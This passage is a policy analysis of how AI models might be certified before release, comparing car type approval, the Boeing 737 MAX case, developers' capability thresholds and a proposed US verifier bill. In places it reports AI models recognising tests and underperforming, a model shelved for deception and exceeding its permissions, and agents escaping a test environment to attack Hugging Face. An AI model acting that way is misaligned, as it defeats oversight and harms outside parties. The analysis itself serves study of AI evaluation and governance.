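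Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van. Engineers can stage this on a track with a dummy and repeat it at several speeds. In simulation, they can vary the light, the road surface and the child's path thousands of times. Drives on public roads rarely include this event, but they show how the car behaves the rest of the time. An audit of the safety-management system examines the company, including whether anyone there would notice that a software update had made the car brake later. Reports from cars in service can reveal situations the engineers had not thought of.

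This mixture is a sensible way to examine a system that nobody can test completely, and it is probably the best model that car regulation offers for AI. But it is less precise than ordinary type approval. Exhaust limits are numerical, whereas somebody has to judge whether a risk is "unreasonable", as providers under the AI Act have to judge whether a risk is acceptable. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation of this technology".

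The maker must still define the conditions in which its system drives. A driverless taxi, for example, can stay within one city and pull over in heavy snow. D, the developer in the hiring example, cannot set such limits for its model M without turning it into a more specific product.

### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected when a test was under way. Laboratories ran the official test on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and switched the emission controls fully on when these matched the test. It reduced the controls on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law permitted. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

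The usual checks on production were of little use against this, because the cars leaving the factory matched the approved type and would have passed again if an inspector had retested them on the rollers. A new prohibition would not have helped much either, because EU law had already banned such "defeat devices" in 2007. The authorities lacked a test that the car could not recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fixing portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

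The EU has since added on-road emissions tests, and the 2018 regulation makes this kind of cheating harder. It gives authorities access to software, allows test values to be chosen within a range, and lets the Commission run its own tests. Makers must also give qualified outside testers the settings they need to repeat the official tests. Article 13 now bans designs that make a vehicle perform differently during a test and break the rules in normal use.

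That wording fits Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote the code on purpose. It fits AI less well, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone designing it to. An authority with full access to the software could in principle have found and read Volkswagen's code, but an examiner with access to M's weights would have billions of unlabelled numbers.

### An aircraft that changed after the assessment

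The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. This version of the 737 had larger engines mounted further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down.

Boeing first assessed a version of MCAS that worked only at high speed. It needed two signals, a steep angle of the wing to the airflow and a high g-force, and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act on a single sensor's reading, and act again after the pilots corrected it. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight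 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the change. But key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they had not known. Boeing had not submitted documents that explained the change in detail. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as US law allows.

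So the certificate covered an aircraft with the more powerful MCAS, while part of the evidence described the weaker one. Under type approval, the maker must report changes and the authority decides which checks to repeat. This works only if the maker understands that a change is important and clearly tells the people whose conclusions depend on it.

AI developers would face the same problem in the last weeks before a release, when they may still be training the model or changing its filters. An examiner could detect any change to the weights by comparing files, but judging its importance is much harder, because a small amount of extra training can alter a model's behaviour on subjects the training did not mention.

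### A certification basis for a model

At the start of an aircraft project, the FAA and the maker agree on the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most come from a standing rulebook. The FAA adds "special conditions" for features the rulebook does not cover, and may also accept an alternative to a requirement if it is equally safe. The maker then proposes how to show compliance with each item, by a test, a calculation or an inspection. One rule requires that everyone aboard a full airliner be able to get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. Others set numerical targets for the frequency of dangerous failures.

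The 2024 report *Certified Safe* proposes doing the same for the most capable AI models. The process would apply to any model whose planned training run exceeds a large amount of computing power. To get permission to train, the developer would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities will develop, and show that agreed safety and security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would monitor the run and write the certification basis, and the developer would plan experiments to satisfy each item in it. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would get a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the developer may legally release it.

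The deployment card is a good idea because it supplies the conditions that a general-purpose model normally lacks and lets the regulator approve a model for some uses but not others. It would do little for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer could not make users follow the card.

The report also defends its choice of aviation by pointing out that, at the time of writing, only two people had died on US commercial flights since 2010. That record is remarkable, but it excludes the 346 people who died abroad in a type of aircraft that the FAA had certified. Pilots, air-traffic controllers and decades of accident investigation also contributed a lot to it, and AI has no equivalent of these yet.

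The proposal depends on whether anyone can write the list. Here are three possible items for model M, after one for an airliner:

| Requirement | Possible experiment | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can leave the aircraft within 90 seconds | Fill the cabin with volunteers and time them | Nothing |
| Outsiders cannot steal M's weights | Hire a skilled team to try | Agreement on how skilled the team must be and how long it gets |
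| M does not enable an untrained person to make a nerve agent | Give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, with and without M | Agreement on the task, and on how much help is too much |
| M keeps within its permissions when it works alone | Give it simulated jobs with chances to exceed them | A list of jobs, and grounds to expect the same behaviour in real ones |

The security item is close to what companies already pay testers to do. The nerve-agent item would be expensive and contentious, but a regulator could probably write it. The last item resembles the driving problem, and without an operational design domain nobody knows which jobs to simulate.

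*Certified Safe* lists, among the main obstacles, the need for a specific, demonstrable and comprehensive list of requirements and for reliable experiments to go with it. Its most urgent recommendations are that researchers improve their tests, that policymakers begin to specify when a model is ready for release, and that somebody develop ways to detect large training runs. It also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers before such a scheme starts, partly because a company could use an unapproved model internally without anyone outside knowing, which an airline could hardly do with an unapproved aircraft.

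Requiring a "comprehensive" list of requirements may set a higher standard than car regulation does. European authorities can work with an incomplete list because they must refuse a dangerous car even if it meets every requirement on the list. An AI regulator could have the same duty, as long as it employed people who understood the models well enough to judge when to refuse one and could defend a refusal against a company that had just spent heavily on training. It would still need an existing rulebook to start from. Special conditions cover only the few new features of an airliner, but they would make up almost the whole certification basis for M, and the regulator would have to negotiate them while the developer was already training the model.

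## How capability thresholds decide whether a model is released

AI developers already use a much shorter list than the one *Certified Safe* calls for when they decide whether to release a model. Each developer picks a few abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as skill at making biological weapons. For each ability, it sets a capability threshold, the level at which it must either add safeguards or hold the model back. It can release a model that is below every threshold with ordinary safeguards.

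This method does not require a model to have an intended purpose, so it avoids the difficulty that prevents model M from getting a CE mark. D can assess whether M could help somebody make a nerve agent without knowing what its customers will do with M. However, a pass covers only the dangers on D's list.

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a US group that tests AI models, lists among the policies' shared parts a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. In outline, D would choose a danger, describe how it would cause harm, set a threshold, test M, decide, add any safeguards M needs,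 and test again.

### From a danger to a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers novel ones. The third covers AI systems that people trust with sensitive work and that could sabotage it, and the fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar risks, and its third version, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

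Anthropic's table has no threshold for hacking, but OpenAI's framework does. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave it only to partners who would use it for defence. According to *Section 1* of an online summary of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic restricted access because of these skills, not because its policy required it. A developer can therefore consider a model unfit for general sale even if the model satisfies the whole policy.

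D then needs a threat model, which describes how the ability could lead to harm. D has to decide who the attacker is, what that person can already do, what stops them now, and which of those obstacles M could remove. These decisions largely determine the tests. For example, if the main obstacle to making a virus is skill with laboratory equipment, a model's score on a virology quiz is weak evidence of danger.

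D then has to specify how much help is too much. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon, potentially as deadly as Covid-19 or worse.

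OpenAI has two cybersecurity thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

These definitions are more specific than "safe", but they are still open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology does not make clear whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices to create a weapon or all of them. A developer could honestly reach opposite verdicts on the same test results, depending on which reading it used.

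Adding numbers to a threshold does not always make it easier to apply. Under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress runs at double its previous rate and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, after people inside the company asked what would happen if AI tools sped up research while something else slowed it down by as much. In that case, the threshold would not count as met. The company writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also revised its novel-weapons threshold in May, so a certificate that cited either threshold would need to give the threshold's version number.

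### Why a failed attempt proves little

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They may use a copy of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, give it software tools, let it reason at length, run it many times and keep the best answer, or train it further on the task. A determined attacker might do the same, so a test without these techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

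Even careful companies have missed some of these techniques. In an October 2024 entry in its online policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests had left out basic ones, including asking the model to reason step by step and picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps.

Tests can show that a model has an ability more conclusively than they can show that it lacks one. If a model writes one working attack on a well-defended browser, it has that ability, however often it fails elsewhere. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out because they chose poor instructions, gave it too little time, or stopped too early. For example, a model that succeeds on average once in a hundred independent attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of failing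 fifty times in a row. A model may also recognise the test and perform below its ability.

A success can mislead too, if the model has already seen the answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that details of those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published, so the attacks using unknown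 flaws are strong evidence that Astra has the ability being tested.

It is harder to show that a model is below a capability threshold than to show that it has reached one. Developers used to rely on tests that were much easier than the real task. A model that could not answer textbook questions about viruses was unlikely to be able to guide somebody through making one. Current models answer such questions well, so the tests can no longer rule out that ability, but good answers don't show that a model has it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

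Developers can also leave a safety margin below a threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give warning well before a model reached a threshold, with a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because nobody could predict abilities well enough to justify it. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" in its tests below the level that worries it, so that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous.

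### A trial with 153 novices

A more direct test of whether a model helps people make viruses is to put people in a laboratory and count how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

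Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task even when they did not finish, which a count of passes and fails would not show.

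So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so these results don't show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

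Weak elicitation may also have limited the trial's results. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. More experienced users might have noticed these errors and got more out of the same models.

Later models may not make those errors. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, about twice as long as the 30 days Hassabis proposes for examining a new model. Developers cannot wait for a trial like this before each release, but such trials are still worth running because they show how far test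 scores can differ from what people manage in a laboratory.

### Who decides

Anthropic's staff draft a "Risk Report" on the company's released models and some internal ones, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is good enough and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern Anthropic, are told of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if it depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create the same risks anyway. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. About once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

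OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced separate staff reports on a model's abilities and its safeguards. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A model at the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case like the one in the new UN rules for driverless cars. The 2025 version of its framework extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

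All three companies therefore set the threshold, run most of the tests and judge the result. They also decide how binding the rule is. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly.

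The argument has some force, but it also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. It welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

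The rewrite also moved Anthropic away from pass-or-fail decisions. *Section 2* of the online summary of Mythos Preview's system card describes less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on the overall level of risk. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks, and the company may conclude that they do even if the risks are significant. The kettle laboratory, by contrast, must fail a kettle that leaks too much current, whatever its benefits.

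### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The EU has given this company practice some legal weight. The AI Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

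For each risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so that the developer considers the next dangerous capability before the model reaches it. The developer then tests the model, drawing out its capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and decides whether the risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin for what the tests might have missed. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment.

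The acceptance decision is the closest thing in EU law to a pass for a model, but the model's developer makes it. The Code does not set the tiers or the acceptable level of risk. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model at about the time of release, and the Commission can later use its powers under Articles 92 and 93 to challenge the developer's conclusion. This provides more outside control than a voluntary policy does.

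Companies may also have two sets of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the AI Act, overlaps with its *Preparedness Framework*, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone claiming that an OpenAI model "met the framework" would have to specify which one.

### Three results that people call a pass

When D announces that M has passed its safety assessment and is ready for release, it could mean any of these:

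> D tested M for a dangerous ability and concluded that M does not have it.

> D could not rule out that M has the ability, and released M with safeguards in case it does.

> M has the ability, and D released it with safeguards that D considers sufficient.

**The ability is absent.** In July 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. If the tests were good, this is the most useful of the three results, because it holds even if somebody steals the weights or removes the filters. But it can stop being true when somebody finds a better way to use the model.

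A model judged not to have reached a capability threshold can be far below it or just below it. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. It had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 earlier in the year, but called that judgement much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it used automated tests and exercises with people to assess whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Mythos 5.2, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that tests like these would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

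The best-known case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's *System card* (2025) reports trials with volunteers, virology questions and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give meaningful help with weapons, so it released the model under stronger protections, called ASL-3. These included filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and tighter security around the weights.

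Opus 4 was one of the models available to the novices in the laboratory trial that summer. The trial does not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it also does not show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious, because precautions are meant to cover effects too small or too uncertain to detect. A release like this tells the public that the developer took a possible danger seriously, but the public still knows no more than the developer about whether the danger is real.

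**The ability is present but guarded.** OpenAI's Astra moved from the second result to this one in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold, and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the company had begun to roll it out by the time Fortune (2026) reported on it a week later.

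To support its confidence in the safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, the predecessor attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Other software monitors for misuse and unauthorised actions, and OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

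These improvements are real, but 8.5 per cent of the trick requests still got past the model itself, and the other layers have to stop those. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it does not define how many successful attacks would be too many. Finding no bad behaviour in a simulation is also weak evidence, for the same reasons as failing to draw out an ability.

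A guarded pass applies to the model together with its safeguards, because the pass depends heavily on them. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of protection. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic's September 2026 decision on Claude Opus 5.5 falls between the last two results. The company treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons, as it had with Opus 5, and applied the corresponding protections. Doing so does not commit Anthropic to the claim that the model would actually enable a novice to make a weapon. The distinction hardly affects the release decision, because the safeguards are the same either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know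 what would happen if the weights leaked.

### When the answer is no

In the autumn's clearest decision against release, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, shortly before its planned launch. The company's stated reason did not involve a capability threshold. Reuters quoted its safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and tended to exceed its permissions.

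This can fit into the procedure as a failure of safeguards. OpenAI counts the model's own good behaviour as one of the safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking skills, because such a model could do serious harm without a malicious user. But an examiner who looked only at abilities would have missed the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra might have been no better at hacking than the model already on sale and still have been less safe to release.

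The consequences were mild compared with a failed type approval. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI deserves credit for accepting those delays. Yet nobody outside the company was responsible for confirming that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or that GPT-6.2 Astra passed by the same standard.

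A decision at release may also come too late. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which no check before release could have prevented. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed, including a two-week pause in some training and new monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of frontier training runs. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

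Reports do not always make clear whether a company has delayed a model's training or its release. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes delayed training. A company that delays only the release can already be using the finished model internally, whereas if it delays training, the dangerous abilities may not exist yet.

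Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. His essay of the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Such laws would leave the basic procedure in place but give outsiders a part in it. As things stand, the three ways of reaching a verdict compare as follows:

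| | CE marking under the AI Act | Type approval | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI system with a stated purpose | A design, and every unit built to it | A model, plus its safeguards unless the ability is absent |
| Requirement | Articles 8 to 15, with few numbers | Detailed technical rules, and no serious risk to safety | No listed ability above a set level, or sufficient safeguards |
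| Evidence | The provider's tests and technical file | Tests by a designated laboratory, and factory checks | Mostly the developer's own tests and expert judgement |
| Decision-maker | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | A public authority | The developer's executives |
| Duration | No fixed limit after internal control; four or five years for a notified body's certificate | Usually no fixed limit, but new rules can end it | Until abilities, safeguards or tests change; Anthropic reports every three to six months |
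| Consequence of a fail | The provider may not sell the system | The maker may not sell the type | More safeguards, limited access or a delay, usually by the developer's own choice |

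## Licensed outside verifiers in the United States

Under a capability-threshold policy, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is fit for release. Some American lawmakers want an outsider's judgement as well. They propose that an agency license and supervise private, independent verification organisations, and that the largest developers be required to hire one. Government staff would not examine every model, and the government would intervene directly only in an emergency.

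The EU's notified bodies work similarly, but they check a product against legal requirements. An American verifier would mostly check how a developer manages risk, using methods the verifier itself had proposed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, sets out such a scheme in detail. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet.

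### Who would need a verifier

The bill places more duties on larger developers. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it by the time it is released. A developer that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer followed it.

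Only a "very large" developer needs a licensed verifier as well. A developer counts as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same three years. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said it focuses on a "handful of companies".

These limits spare small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a firm's models are. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model would not need a verifier until its three-year revenue passed $5 billion. Officials could raise the limits but not lower them, which is odd because the bill also requires them to allow for advances in efficiency, which make powerful models cheaper to train.

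### Getting and losing a licence

A firm that wants to verify models for developers large enough to need a verifier would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. The application would include a plan setting out the firm's tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, how it would keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications.

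Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that V is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models V assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No plan can guarantee that, so an official who read the words strictly could never grant a licence.

V would therefore design much of its own assessment. The rules would set minimum requirements, but a competitor could test for hacking skill quite differently and still hold a licence. Anyone comparing the two firms' reports would need to know what both plans contained.

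V could lose its licence for misleading the Under Secretary, departing seriously from its plan, losing its independence or using obsolete methods. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless V could show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that D had failed to make them. This rule gives V a good reason to look hard for faults. It also encourages V to recommend more corrections than it thinks necessary, since any recommendation that D ignored might later save V's licence. The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

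D would have one year to hire a verifier, starting on the day the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take a new client. If the Under Secretary never licensed such a verifier, D would not have to hire one.

### What the verifier could see

The bill would require the developer to give the verifier timely access to unredacted documents, records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The list does not mention the model's weights, so the developer and verifier might disagree about whether the verifier needed them. The developer could impose security rules, as long as they were narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. A developer that refused access required by the bill could be fined up to $1 million a day.

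The verifier could bring in specialists, such as virologists, for part of the work, but would remain responsible for all of it. The assessment would also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally, which a check at release misses.

### Reports, replies and opinions

V would decide how often to report, with at least one report every six months. Each report would go to D and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would leave D less room to negotiate the findings before an official saw them. If V later decided that an earlier finding no longer held, perhaps because M had shown a new ability, it would have to send a supplemental report. The deadlines are short:

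| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| V sends its report | At least every six months | Within 7 days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds |
| D tells V what it has done or will do about the problems | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| V signs an opinion on whether that is adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| D sends its response and V's opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

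For example, V might report on 1 March that D's monitoring software misses some attempts by M to reach outside servers. If D replies on 15 March that it will install a better monitor by June, V has until 22 March to sign its opinion. A week is long enough to read D's plan but probably not to test a new safeguard. The bill lets V base its opinion on action D "intends to take", so V could approve a monitor that does not exist yet. The Under Secretary could later order another assessment to check that D had installed it.

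D would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days. The bill does not require D to publish V's signed opinion, the part that most resembles a verdict, so the public could learn that V had found a fault but not whether V accepted the remedy. D would not have to publish supplemental reports either, so a favourable report could stay on its website for months after V had told the government that its findings no longer held. State attorneys general could ask to receive the supplemental reports, but the public would have no such right.

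An unfavourable opinion would not automatically stop D from selling M. The bill's fines are for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, and D could also be fined for not following its own framework. None of these fines covers releasing a model that V considers badly protected, although the licensing rules might require some corrections. D would not need V's approval to release a model, and could launch a new one between regular reports.

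### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

A licensed verifier would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The developer meets this test if its protections are good enough that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of each.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. Biased rankings from the hiring tool T would not count, no matter how many applicants they harmed.

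A verifier could apply the test by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose the verifier estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of one death a year. If the model's medical uses save 200 lives a year, the benefits far outweigh the harm and the developer meets the test.

Suppose a cheap filter would reduce the chance of the attack to 1 in 10,000. The bill's test would not require D to install it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Industrial safety rules commonly require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and a rule like that would require the filter. The bill's test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

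Whether D passes could depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. Another verifier might give M a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and D fails. If the chance is one in a million, it adds 10, and D passes. The novice trial in the previous section shows how hard it is to measure even the help that a model gives in a laboratory, which is only one part of such an estimate.

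The benefits are hard to estimate too. If a rival sells a similar model that would save the same 200 lives, it is unclear whether V should count them as benefits of M. The bill does not settle this, and it does not require a report to estimate benefits. V's staff would presumably be experts in weapons, computer security and AI, with no special knowledge of how much a model helps hospitals or schools.

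It is reasonable for the test to count benefits, because a rule that ignored them could keep a model off the market even if the model saved many more lives than it endangered. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, though they have trial results for both. Anthropic already does this weighing for general-purpose models in its Risk Reports, and the bill would have an outsider check that kind of judgement.

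### An opinion about a company

If V were satisfied, its conclusion would amount to this:

> Verifier V assessed developer D's risk management from January to June 2028, using the methods in V's licensed plan. V judges that what D has done and intends to do is adequate to keep the benefits of D's frontier models greater than their catastrophic risk.

This statement is about the developer, not the model. The verifier may well test the model, but it does so to learn whether the developer's precautions work. The verifier's lead assessor formally certifies only that the report is accurate and complete, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules. The opinion on the developer's precautions is instead a "professional judgment".

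V's opinion would be more like a company's financial audit than the mark on a kettle. An auditor states whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company, and investors know (or should know) that this does not make the shares a good purchase. Similarly, a buyer could not take V's opinion to mean that M was safe for a particular job. The opinion would still help a government judge whether D was careful, and it would remain relevant after D replaced M with a new model.

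### When the government could stop a model

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce, rather than V, would issue a definite "no". If V found that M's protections were inadequate in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of M with or without a referral from V.

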